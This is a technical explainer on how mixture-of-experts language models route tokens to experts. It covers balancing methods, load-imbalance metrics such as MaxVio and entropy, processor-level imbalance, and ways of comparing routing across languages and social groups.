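# Measuring routing bias and resilience to pathological routing in mixture-of-experts models

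## How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens and how routing can go wrong

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network, now usually a large language model, that contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. A small learned component, the router, selects which experts to run. Engineers can therefore add parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) without a matching rise in computation per word. Most of the leading open language models of 2026 have this design, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026).

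The compute saving depends on the router. When the router chooses badly, some experts sit idle while others are overloaded and delay the whole system, or tokens go to experts that handle them poorly.

### One token through one layer

A language model first splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with E of them, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from DeepSeek, has 61 layers, and all but the first three have 256 experts,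 from which the router selects eight for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

Take a token that arrives at such a layer as the vector $x$. The router holds a vector of weights $w_i$ for each expert and computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i = w_i \cdot x$. A softmax router turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

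$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}}$$

Top-k routing then keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Call that set $S$, and write $F_i(x)$ for the output of expert i. The layer computes the weighted sum

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} p_i \, F_i(x)$$

and adds it to the vector that came in, through a bypass known as the residual connection. Many models first divide each $p_i$ by the sum over the selected experts. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, give the reason: if the router spreads its probability widely, the selected experts hold only a small part of it, and without the division the token would get a faint output for that reason alone.

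DeepSeek-V3 uses a sigmoid router instead. It scores each expert separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, and normalises only over the selected set:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}, \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}, \qquad y = F_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, F_i(x)$$

The extra term is a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's choices. Shared experts are optional, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has none (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*).

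Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 after normalization. Sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so the same two experts run, but with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

The next layer has its own router and selects experts again, so two tokens from one sentence can take quite different paths. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor model that replaces the sigmoid with the square root of softplus. Its first few layers don't learn their routes but assign experts by a fixed hash of the token's identity, so context doesn't affect the route in those layers.

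### Why training needs balancing

With N tokens and k experts for each, a layer makes N × k assignments. An expert's load is its share of these assignments, and its fair share is 1/E. Nothing in the formulas above pushes loads towards fair shares, and training pushes them away because an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) observed in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that the favoured experts train faster and the router then selects them even more. The router ends up giving large weights to the same few experts every time, which is called routing collapse.

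The older remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the quantity that training minimises. In the form that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, made standard, it is

$$L = \alpha \, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of assignments that went to expert i, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With perfectly even routing the part after $\alpha$ equals 1. If one of four experts takes 70% of both assignments and probability, and the others take 10% each, it is 2.08. The $f_i$ are counts and have no gradient, so training can lower the penalty only through the $P_i$, and it presses hardest on the experts with the most tokens.

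That pressure competes with learning to predict text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a small $\alpha$ let routing collapse while a large one made the model noticeably worse. Their alternative was the selection offset, a number $b_i$ for each expert that enters the selection and nothing else. The router picks the k experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, but the mixing weights still come from the plain $s_i$. After each training step, every offset moves by a small fixed amount u, usually 0.001:

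$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{E} - \text{load}_i\right)$$

The offset falls for overloaded experts and rises for underloaded ones. In the sigmoid example, an offset of −0.3 on expert 2 lowers its selection score from 0.73 to 0.43, below expert 3's 0.50, so expert 3 runs instead. The weights are computed from the scores without offsets, 0.88 and 0.50, and become 0.64 and 0.36.

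In a model with one billion parameters, the offset cut the busiest expert's excess over its fair share from 72% to 4%, averaged over layers, and slightly improved text prediction. The better prediction probably had less to do with the offset itself than with how many sequences each method balanced over. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran both methods over the same whole batch of 512 sequences and got a perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) of 8.04 with the loss and 8.08 with the offset.

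Most recent open models still use the offset, and several, including DeepSeek-V4, add a weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence. Adjusting the offset by a fixed step is slow. In small models that Hernanz trained with an optimiser called Muon, the router of the first mixture-of-experts layer came to favour the same experts for all tokens. The offsets needed hundreds of steps to catch up, and meanwhile the busiest expert averaged four to seven times its fair share, out of a possible eight. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, avoids fixed steps by using quantile balancing. The method, as *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains it, measures how far an expert's score falls short of the cutoff on each token, then sets the offset so that the expert receives exactly its balanced share of the tokens, k/E.

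### Capacity limits and the wait for the busiest processor

Balancing evens out expert loads on average, but a single batch can still be uneven. Some models therefore limit each expert to $c \cdot Nk/E$ assignments per batch, where c is the capacity factor, and drop any assignments beyond that. In a model with k = 1, a dropped token skips the layer's experts and passes through the residual connection unchanged. A high limit wastes reserved capacity. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that at c = 2, a common choice, at least half of it stays empty. DeepSeek-V3 sets no limit and drops no tokens.

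The rule for choosing what to drop affects accuracy a good deal. In *Capacity-Aware Inference*, He, Cai and colleagues (2025) imposed capacity limits on a trained model during inference. Without a limit, the model averaged 64.0 across eight benchmarks. At c = 1.5, dropping the assignments with the lowest router scores lowered the average to 63.1, while dropping the tokens that came last in the batch lowered it to 55.1.

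Limits exist mainly because of expert parallelism. A large model does not fit on one processor, so engineers spread each layer's experts over several. Each token goes to the processors that hold its experts, and the batch can start the next layer only when all of them have finished. With one expert per processor, the busiest expert therefore determines how long the layer takes. In the worst case, the router sends every token to the same k experts, and each receives E/k times its fair share, or 32 times for DeepSeek-V3.

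Hernanz collects two real cases from developers' own reports that get some way towards that ceiling. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the load on the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer drifted from 4.8 to about 12 times its fair share during training, while the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 froze its router during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its fair share. A model that was balanced in training can also become unbalanced in use, because users send different text from the training data. DeepSeek therefore keeps extra copies of busy experts and periodically updates which experts it copies, for example every ten minutes, based on the traffic it observes.

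When a processor holds several experts, the time it takes depends on their combined load. Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, illustrate this with two processors and four experts. If the two busiest experts in a layer share a processor, the other processor has to wait for it. Swapping one of them with an expert on the other processor removes most of the wait without changing the routing. Processors with equal loads can still take different times because their speeds vary, even within the same type. Among 128 processors of the same type, Wawdhane and colleagues measured 27.7% higher throughput on the fastest than on the slowest.

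### Three meanings of "bias"

The literature uses "bias" for three different things. Engineers who write about balancing usually mean the number $b_i$. "Selection offset" is less likely to be misread, since $b_i$ is a control setting and doesn't imply unfairness.

"Bias" can also mean a tilt towards certain experts, which the router scores higher across nearly all inputs. The offset exists to cancel such a tilt, so it can also hide the tilt from anyone who looks only at the loads. If a router scores expert 1 higher than expert 2 by 0.1 on every token, their loads become equal only when expert 1's offset is about 0.1 lower than expert 2's. Hernanz measures the tilt as the gap between the largest and smallest offsets in a layer.

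The remaining sense of "routing bias" is that the router sends different kinds of input to different experts, such as Thai text to one set and English text to another. This can happen even when loads are equal and every offset is zero, and it isn't necessarily harmful. ElKady and colleagues traced a model that handles sound, video and text, and found that in the first 28 of its 48 layers, each kind of input went to almost the same experts whatever the topic (an average overlap of 0.97, where 1 means identical sets). That looks like a sensible division of labour. The term "routing bias" properly covers both the tilt towards particular experts and the difference between inputs, but not the offset.

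### Four ways routing can fail

Four routing failures are worth measuring separately: overload, unequal treatment, a poor choice of experts, and instability. They often occur together, but none implies the others, as a toy layer can show. The layer has four experts, A to D, with k = 1. A is best at English nouns, B at all other English words, C at Thai nouns, and D at all other Thai words. A batch holds 80 tokens, 20 of each type. Each token goes to the expert that suits it best, and none of the four failures is present.

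Suppose only the demand changes, to 70 English tokens and 10 Thai tokens. Experts A and B now receive 35 tokens each, and C and D receive five each. If A and B share a processor, it handles 70 tokens while the other handles ten and then waits. This is overload, even though every token still reaches its best expert, quality does not fall for either language, and the routes are repeatable. If A instead shares a processor with C, and B with D, each processor handles 40 tokens, which removes the overload even though the expert loads are exactly as uneven as before.

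Load can be uneven even when routing is good, because demand for specialised experts varies. A router that kept every load equal on every batch would have to send some tokens to the wrong experts. Qiu and colleagues have the best evidence that this harms performance in practice. Common training software applied the balancing loss to a few sequences at a time, so the router had to spread even a passage of pure program code over all experts. When they balanced over the whole batch instead, clear specialists emerged for mathematics and code, and the score of a model with 15 billion parameters on a school mathematics test rose from 48.1 to 54.3. In a control run, balancing over equally few tokens drawn at random from the whole batch worked almost as well, which supports their explanation that the gain came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. Load figures still matter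 for speed, and an attacker may try to concentrate load deliberately, but the figures cannot show whether the routing is good.

Users can be treated unequally even when loads are even and the router makes the best available choice for every token. If there are again 20 tokens of each type, but C and D were trained on little Thai, they will handle Thai tokens badly, though still better than A or B would, and Thai speakers will get worse answers.

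A poor choice of experts can be just as hard to see. If the router swaps A with B and C with D, every noun goes to the expert for other words and every other word goes to the expert for nouns, but each expert still receives 20 tokens and both languages lose equally. Detecting this in a real model is hard because nobody knows the correct routes. To work around this, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages and built a reference router that reserved four experts for each language. Models with this router predicted text better than models with any learned router they tested, provided that it fixed the routes of only about half the tokens, those most typical of their language, and left the rest, such as digits and names, to learned routing. Because each router was trained with its own experts, the result shows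 that learned routing divided the work among experts less well than was possible, but it doesn't show that a trained router sent particular tokens to the wrong experts.

Finally, routing can be unstable because top-k selection has a hard cutoff. If the scores at the cutoff are 0.500 and 0.499, a tiny change in the input can swap one expert for another. Suppose experts A and B are equally good at all English, and C and D at all Thai. A stray space at the end of a prompt sends ten tokens from A to B and ten from B to A, with the same exchange between C and D. Loads, fairness and average quality stay the same, but the answer may change for no good reason because equally good experts do not produce identical outputs. Capacity limits are another source of instability, since they make a token's treatment depend on the other requests in its batch. He and colleagues call dropping tokens by position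 unstable because reordering the same sequences can change which tokens lose their expert.

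## Recording routing decisions and measuring expert load

Overload is the easiest of the four failures to measure because it requires little more than counting how often each expert ran. Most published measures of routing health start from this count, but they are sensitive to different kinds of unevenness, and their values depend heavily on which tokens are counted.

### What to log

The core record is the list of k selected experts for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. This list doesn't show which experts the router scored highest, because the selection offset can reverse the router's ranking. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined several open models and found that in some layers of Kimi K3 the offset overrides the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens. Occasionally it promotes experts that the router had ranked below 400th. A log therefore needs the scores before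 and after the offset. In a deployed model the offsets stay fixed, so storing the raw scores and one copy of the offsets per layer is enough, but in training the offsets change at every step.

The log should also mark whether the model read each token or generated it. A model reads a prompt in large blocks, often thousands of tokens at once (prefill), but generates its answer one token at a time for each request (decode). *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B were split over two processors, the busier one received 1.28 times the average number of tokens during prefill and 1.75 times during decode. The other processor waited only 5 to 25 microseconds per layer during decode, compared with 290 when the model read prompts of 8,000 tokens. A log that doesn't separate the phases mixes these two imbalances, even though the smaller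 one causes the longer wait.

Each entry needs labels describing the input, such as its language, whether it is text or an image, and which product or test set it came from. It also needs the token's sequence and batch, which can't be recovered from totals later. If the system has a capacity limit, the log should flag dropped assignments, where the router selected an expert but the expert never processed the token. Calculating processor loads also requires a record of which experts were on which processors at the time, including any extra copies.

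Storage limits how much routing data can be kept. DeepSeek-V3, with eight selections in each of 58 layers, makes 464 selections per token. At one byte per selection, a million tokens take up about half a gigabyte. Keeping all 256 scores per layer at two bytes each would take about 30 gigabytes for the same tokens. A reasonable compromise is to keep the selections for most traffic and the full scores for a random sample of requests. The sample should consist of whole requests rather than scattered tokens, because several later measures need intact sequences.

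Much less detailed logs than this are enough to compute processor loads. In *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*, Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) patched the component that sends tokens between processors so that it recorded, for each layer, how many tokens each processor sent to each of the others. These counts can't be used for any measure that needs scores or individual tokens.

### Load measures on one example

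If a layer with eight experts and k = 2 processes 1,000 tokens, it makes 2,000 assignments, and an equal split would give each expert 250. In this example, the experts receive 500, 300, 250, 250, 200, 200, 200 and 100. Here $n_i$ is the count for expert i, $\bar n$ is the average count, and $f_i$ is the load, the expert's share of all assignments.

MaxVio, short for maximal violation, is the most common measure. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with the selection offset:

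$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i n_i - \bar n}{\bar n} = E \max_i f_i - 1$$

In this layer, MaxVio is (500 − 250)/250 = 1.0, so the busiest expert receives 100% more than its fair share. Since no expert can receive more than E/k times its fair share, MaxVio can't exceed E/k − 1, which is 3 here. Some papers leave out the subtraction and would report 500/250 = 2.0. Hernanz calls that version the overload.

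The ceiling of E/k can also be used to check published figures. Ma and colleagues report ratios of the busiest expert to the average expert of about 14 to 31 for five open models. In four of the five, the ratio exceeds E/k, the maximum possible for one expert's load in one layer. Those ratios must therefore use some other count or average, so they are not comparable with MaxVio plus one.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean, here 109/250 = 0.44. It reflects the load on every expert, not only the busiest. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), an early application of these models to images, used its square as a training penalty. The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, likewise measures imbalance across all experts. It is half the average absolute difference between two loads, divided by the mean load, here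 0.22.

Normalised routing entropy is

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i \log f_i$$

and comes to 0.96. This is the entropy of the loads, which is easy to confuse with the entropy of the router's probabilities for a single token. Shahout, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *From Score Distributions to Balance*, measure the per-token kind to see how decided the router is. The two can be far apart. A router that is certain about every token, but sends different tokens to different experts, has low entropy per token and even loads.

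The effective number of experts answers the question of how many equally busy experts would be as concentrated as the observed loads. It has two definitions in current use. Hernanz takes the exponential of the entropy (before normalisation), which gives 7.3 of the eight experts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop MoE*, use the inverse sum of squares:

$$N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i^2} = \frac{E}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

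This gives 6.7. As the right-hand side shows, this measure carries the same information as the coefficient of variation (CV), so tracking both is unnecessary.

Falke and colleagues define utilisation as

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\!\left(f_i, \tfrac{1}{E}\right)$$

This measure counts each expert's assignments only up to its fair share. In the example it is 0.85, so 15% of the assignments (300 of 2,000) would have to move to other experts to make the loads even.

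Three other ways to spread the 2,000 assignments help to show how the measures behave.

| Measure | Even loads | Example layer | Four experts idle, four with 500 each | Two experts take everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxVio | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 1.73 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
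| Effective experts (entropy) | 8 | 7.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Effective experts (squares) | 8 | 6.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilisation | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

MaxVio is the same for the example layer and for the layer with half its experts idle because it depends only on the load of the busiest expert. It does not change with how the remaining load is distributed among the other experts.

Entropy has the opposite weakness, because it can stay close to its maximum when one expert is severely overloaded. Consider a layer with 256 experts in which one expert receives 16 times its fair share and the other 255 split the rest evenly. MaxVio is 15, but normalised entropy is still 0.98 and utilisation 0.94, both of which look healthy. The two effective numbers of experts also differ, at 228 when computed from entropy and 136 from squared load shares, because squaring gives a dominant expert more weight. An "effective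 number of experts" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

One also cannot compare normalised entropy between models with different numbers of experts, E. When half the experts are idle and the rest share the load equally, it is 0.67 for E = 8 and 0.875 for E = 256. MaxVio has the same problem because its maximum depends on E/k.

These measures also don't show which experts are busiest. If expert 1 is the busiest in one batch and expert 8 in the next, every value in the table can stay the same. Hernanz tracks these shifts with load churn, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the experts' loads from one logged step to the next. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different set of experts).

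MaxVio and utilisation are a good choice for a team that wants only two numbers per layer, because each detects a problem that the other detects poorly. MaxVio is sensitive to a single overloaded expert, while utilisation is sensitive to widespread idleness.

### From experts to processors

Speed depends on processors, so the counts have to be added up by processor. If processor r holds the set of experts $\mathcal{E}_r$ and there are P processors, then

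$$L_r = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}_r} n_i, \qquad R = \frac{\max_r L_r}{\frac{1}{P}\sum_r L_r}$$

*PROBE* (2026) uses this definition and calls it the imbalance ratio. If the eight experts in the example are placed on four processors, two each in the order listed, the processors receive 800, 500, 400 and 300 assignments. The average is 500, so R is 1.6. Pairing the experts as 500 + 100, 300 + 200, 250 + 200 and 250 + 200 instead reduces the busiest processor's load to 600 and R to 1.2, without changing any routing decisions. No other pairing gives a lower R, because the busiest expert is already paired with the least busy one.

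Copying an expert can balance the load better than rearranging the experts. If the experts return to the listed order and the fourth processor gets a second copy of the busiest one, with that expert's tokens split evenly between the two copies, the loads become 550, 500, 400 and 550, and R is 1.1. Shahout and colleagues describe the general case with a table that gives the fraction of each expert's work that runs on each processor.

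R and MaxVio constrain each other. If every processor holds the same number of experts and no expert is copied, R is at most MaxVio + 1 and at least (MaxVio + 1) × P/E. In the example, where MaxVio is 1.0, R can be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.0 on four processors, but must be 2.0 on eight processors with one expert each. Spreading a model over more processors therefore tends to raise R even when the routing stays the same. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where R per forward pass (one run of a batch through the model) averaged 1.20 on four processors, 1.44 on eight, 1.84 on 16 and 2.24 on 24. R is hard to interpret without the number of processors and the placement of experts.

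During reading, the time taken depends fairly directly on R. In *ISER-MoE*, an optimised mixture-of-experts routine took 513 + 1,051R microseconds on eight processors with 8,192 tokens each. Perfect balance (R = 1) would therefore take 1,564 microseconds, and an R of 1.44 would add about 30%.

The evidence is mixed on how well R predicts generation time. Shahout and colleagues found that the time for a generation step grows almost linearly with R combined over the layers. But *RankCast* (2026) reports that with moderate batches, a processor spends most of its time loading the weights of the experts it needs, and a few more tokens for an expert that is already loaded add almost no time. Suppose one processor runs two experts on ten tokens each, and another runs five experts on two tokens each. The first determines R because it has 20 tokens and the second has ten, but the second probably takes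 longer because it has to load five sets of weights. When loading weights takes most of the time, the largest number of active experts on any processor is the better measure. R also doesn't detect idle experts. In the layer where four experts receive all the tokens, pairing each busy expert with an idle one gives an R of exactly 1.0.

### Why pooling changes the result

Pooling means adding up counts over several batches, layers or sources before computing a measure. Imbalances then cancel when the experts overloaded in one count are underloaded in another. Suppose a layer has eight experts, and a batch of code sends 500 assignments to each of experts 1 to 4, while a batch of prose sends 500 to each of experts 5 to 8. MaxVio is 1.0 for each batch and 0 for the two together.

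Pooling can make routing look more even than it was, but never less even. The pooled value is never higher than the token-weighted average of the separate values for MaxVio, the coefficient of variation and R (if experts stay where they are), and never lower for normalised entropy and utilisation.

Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish several versions of MaxVio. The global version counts over a whole validation set, about 71 million tokens, and describes how evenly the experts are used in the long run. The batch version counts over one training batch. A third covers only the tokens that the processors handle together in one computation step, where imbalance determines how long the processors wait. The selection offset reduced the global version from 72% to 4%, but this doesn't show how evenly the load was spread in any one step.

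How much this matters depends on the size and variety of the batches. In the trace from *ISER-MoE*, each forward pass on eight processors handled about 65,000 tokens from many requests. R averaged 1.44 per pass and was 1.41 for the whole trace, so pooling lowered it only slightly. The gap would be far larger with a few dozen tokens per pass, as when generating text for a handful of users.

Load should be counted separately for each layer, because expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next and the sum of their loads is meaningless. Averaging a measure over layers is legitimate, but it can hide one bad layer. If 39 layers have a busiest expert at 1.2 times its fair share and one layer has an expert at 12 times, close to what Hernanz collected about Nemotron 3 Ultra, the average MaxVio is 0.47, which looks like mild imbalance in every layer. Ma and colleagues found a similar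 spike in a smaller Nemotron model, where one layer out of 23 had a Gini coefficient of 0.63 and no other layer was above 0.40. Reporting the worst layer next to the median avoids the problem and requires no extra measurements.

Imbalances from different data sources can cancel in a pooled count, just as those from different batches can. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) describes this in models that process images and text. The balancing loss in training acts on the combined count, so it can be low even when image tokens overload the same experts that text tokens neglect. Suppose text sends 70% of its assignments to expert A and 30% to expert B, and images do the reverse. An equal mix gives a 50:50 split, but if users upload more pictures and images reach 90% of the tokens, expert B's share rises to 66%. Separate counts for text and images would reveal this risk while the pooled count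 still looked balanced.

A single sequence is too small a sample for measuring expert load for most purposes, because specialised experts make its loads uneven even when routing is working properly. Falke and colleagues always compute utilisation over the whole batch for all processors, and warn that the value varies a great deal with the scope.

Pooling routing counts over time can also hide abrupt changes. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, Sha (2026) converted a video-generation model into a mixture of experts with two routed experts per layer, and tracked the share of tokens that went to the less popular one. In layer 4, in a run with a nonlinear router, the share was 40.20% at step 2,000, 26.80% at step 3,000 and 16.08% at step 5,000. Multiplying each share by its step number gives 804 every time, which is exactly what a running total since the start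 of training would produce if the expert had received no tokens after step 2,000. Several other layers fit the same pattern. If the figures are running totals, the expert stopped receiving tokens abruptly, and the gradual decline that Sha describes is a result of averaging over all earlier steps. Counts should therefore restart at every logging interval.

### How much unevenness is chance

Even a router with no preferences produces uneven counts. Suppose it picks k of the E experts at random for each token. The count for one expert then has a mean of Nk/E and a variance of N(k/E)(1 − k/E), so its standard deviation relative to its mean is $\sqrt{(E/k - 1)/N}$. MaxVio looks at the largest of E such counts, which gives approximately

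$$\text{MaxVio}_{\text{chance}} \approx z_E \sqrt{\frac{E/k - 1}{N}}$$

where $z_E$ is the average size of the largest of E draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.6 for 128 draws.

For a layer with 128 experts and k = 8, this is about 0.3 with 1,000 tokens and about 0.03 with 100,000. An unbiased router would therefore produce a MaxVio of 0.3 on a 1,000-token test, but the same value on a 100,000-token test is clear evidence of bias. With 64 tokens, a plausible size for one step of generation, chance alone raises MaxVio well above 1. In the worked example, with eight experts and 1,000 tokens, chance accounts for about 0.08 of the observed 1.0.

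The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens share a topic and a language and often go to the same experts. If tokens came in groups of ten that all took the same route, 1,000 tokens would carry as much information as 100 independent ones, and the chance level would rise from 0.3 to about 1. The right group size isn't known in advance, so a simple safeguard is to split the requests at random into two halves and compute the expert loads in each. Experts that are overloaded because of the router will be overloaded in both halves, while those overloaded by chance will mostly differ between the halves.

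Measuring routing at a single step can make noise look like a trend. Ma and colleagues fed random tokens to two models to test whether larger batches made the routing more uneven. Measured from a single logged step, the Gini coefficient appeared to rise with batch size, by 17% in one model and 40% in the other. When they repeated the measurement with three random seeds and ten logged steps per run, the readings at a fixed batch size varied by more than the apparent increase, and the averages were flat across batch sizes.

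Varying the batch size can also help separate noise from systematic imbalance, because only noise shrinks as the token count grows. Wang and colleagues plotted MaxVio against the number of tokens in a computation step. With the selection offset, MaxVio kept falling as the step grew, which suggests that most of the remaining imbalance was due to chance. With the balancing loss, it levelled off, so part of the imbalance was systematic.

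Load imbalance that arises by chance keeps the processors in a batch waiting as long as the same imbalance caused by a biased router, but it is not evidence that the router is biased.

### What even load cannot show

Experts may do little that is useful even when a model passes all these checks, with even loads in every batch and every layer. Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters that all reached a utilisation of about 0.96, but those that balanced load over more sequences at a time predicted text substantially better.

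Expert loads can be equal even when some experts always receive the same tokens. *Expert Race* (2025) gives a toy case with four experts and k = 2, where experts 1 and 2 always receive the same tokens, and so do experts 3 and 4. All four loads are equal, but each pair acts as one wider expert, so the router is choosing one of two. Counting how often each pair of experts is selected for the same token can detect this, but the log must keep each token's full set of selected experts, not just totals.

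The most developed criticism of MaxVio is in *The Death of z-Loss in Modern LLMs* (2026), a post by Li, Jin and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of collapse. In over-specialisation, a few experts win most of the tokens and the rest learn little. MaxVio was designed for this case. In under-specialisation, every expert receives its fair share of tokens, but the router has hardly any preference among experts, so they see similar tokens and stay interchangeable. MaxVio is then close to zero even though capacity is being wasted. They experimented on very sparse models of about 50 billion parameters, with eight of 512 experts active in each layer, and found early layers more prone to under-specialisation and later layers more prone to over-specialisation.

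The argument is worth taking seriously because the balancing loss and the selection offset both act on counts. A count-based measure therefore mostly reflects whether the balancing worked, and it is unlikely to also show whether the router learned anything.

Li and colleagues propose two additional diagnostics. The top-k margin is the difference in raw score between a token's highest-ranked expert and the last one selected. A margin close to zero means the selected experts have nearly equal scores. MaxVio-mass uses the MaxVio formula but replaces each expert's count with the sum of its mixing weights. Suppose each of 100 tokens selects expert A or B with a weight of 0.9 and expert C or D with a weight of 0.1, and every expert receives 50 assignments. Ordinary MaxVio is 0 because the counts are equal. The summed weights are 45, 45, 5 and 5, so MaxVio-mass is 0.8, which reflects the 90% of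 the output weighting that goes to A and B.

*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* pointed out five years earlier that the reverse can also happen, with total weights even across experts while a few experts get all the assignments. Counts and weights measure different aspects of load, and both take little compute.

The top-k margin also has a flaw, because it compares only the selected experts. If two of eight experts have a logit of 3 and the other six have 0, then with k = 2 the margin is zero, which suggests no preference even though the router clearly favors those two. Wang, Ma and colleagues avoid this with the median margin ratio, which divides the probability of the top expert by that of the expert in the middle of the ranking and takes the typical value over tokens. The ratio is 1 when all experts are equally probable and about 20 in this example. They used it on small models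 that pass each token through the same layers several times. As they rearranged the same experts into fewer and wider layers, the loads became less even, the ratio rose, and the models predicted text better. That fits the view that preference matters more than balance. But the measures of load and preference both depend on the number of experts per layer, which also changed, and Wang, Ma and colleagues treat only the direction of each trend as meaningful.

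Experts that receive many tokens can also contribute almost nothing to the model's output. Jin and colleagues trained models of 60 and 180 billion parameters with 768 experts per layer, using a selection offset. In the lowest layers, the experts' weights shrank during training, in some cases to less than a tenth of their initial size. Training and validation losses kept falling normally, and the load measures eventually looked healthy. Yet switching off all the routed experts in an affected layer hardly changed the model's quality, because the tokens were spread evenly across experts whose output was negligible. Adding a training objective for the first of these layers during 4,000 of the 135,000 steps prevented the shrinkage in the larger model and raised its scores on two general-knowledge tests by 2.8 and 4.8 points. They also report collapsed layers in released models, including Qwen3.5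 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

The size of the weights is therefore worth logging, though it doesn't prove that an expert is useful either. Changes to the optimiser kept the weights at a normal size without a matching improvement in test scores. Low load is also a poor guide to which experts a model can do without. Wang, Ma and colleagues switched off the least-used experts, which together carried 10% of the traffic. In seven of eight models, this did more harm than switching off randomly chosen groups with the same traffic did on average.

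Sha's video model gave the starkest results. After 2,000 training steps with a simple linear router, about 26 of the 30 layers looked healthy by usage, yet the two routed experts' outputs for the same tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Sha concludes that the experts had learned the same features, but the set-up suggests a simpler explanation. Both experts began as exact copies of one network, and the training settings list them as frozen, with only the router and the shared expert being trained. Two frozen copies give the same output whatever the router does. The experiment does show that healthy usage figures don't rule out duplicate experts, but it is not evidence that poor routing makes experts alike.

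## Comparing routing across languages and social groups

Measures of expert load usually pool all traffic, so they can miss very uneven routing for a small group of users. Suppose a layer has eight experts and k = 2. English makes up 90% of the tokens, and the router spreads them evenly over all eight experts. A minority language makes up the other 10%, and the router always sends it to experts 1 and 2. Experts 1 and 2 each receive 16.25% of all assignments, and the others receive 11.25% each. Pooled normalised entropy is 0.993 and pooled MaxVio is 0.3, so the layer looks balanced. For the minority language alone, normalised entropy is 0.333 and MaxVio is 3, the highest value this layer allows.

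Computing the same measures for each group separately is enough to reveal the difference. Finding out whether it harms anyone takes more work.

### How to compare two groups

The texts should differ in the attribute of interest and in as little else as possible. Language comparisons use translations of the same passages, usually from FLORES-200, a public collection of sentences in about 200 languages. For social groups, the prompts differ in one word, such as "The female doctor said that" and "The male doctor said that". Each text goes through the model separately. The routing counts should leave out padding and chat-template tokens, which are the same for every group and would make the groups look more alike.

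For each group and layer, dividing each expert's assignments by the group's total gives the group's load distribution. (Some studies record the share of tokens that select each expert instead. Those shares add up to k, so they need dividing by k first.) The entropy H of the distribution shows how concentrated the group's routing is. The Jensen–Shannon divergence shows how far apart two groups' distributions p and q are:

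$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for groups that share no experts. In the example, English has an entropy of 3 bits and the minority language has 1, for a mean of 2 bits. The average of the two distributions has an entropy of 2.55 bits, so the divergence is 2.55 − 2 = 0.55 bits. This calculation counts both groups equally, whatever their share of the traffic. Weighting them 90 to 10 would give only 0.18 bits, and the divergence would shrink further as the minority language became rarer, which is the same flaw that pooling has.

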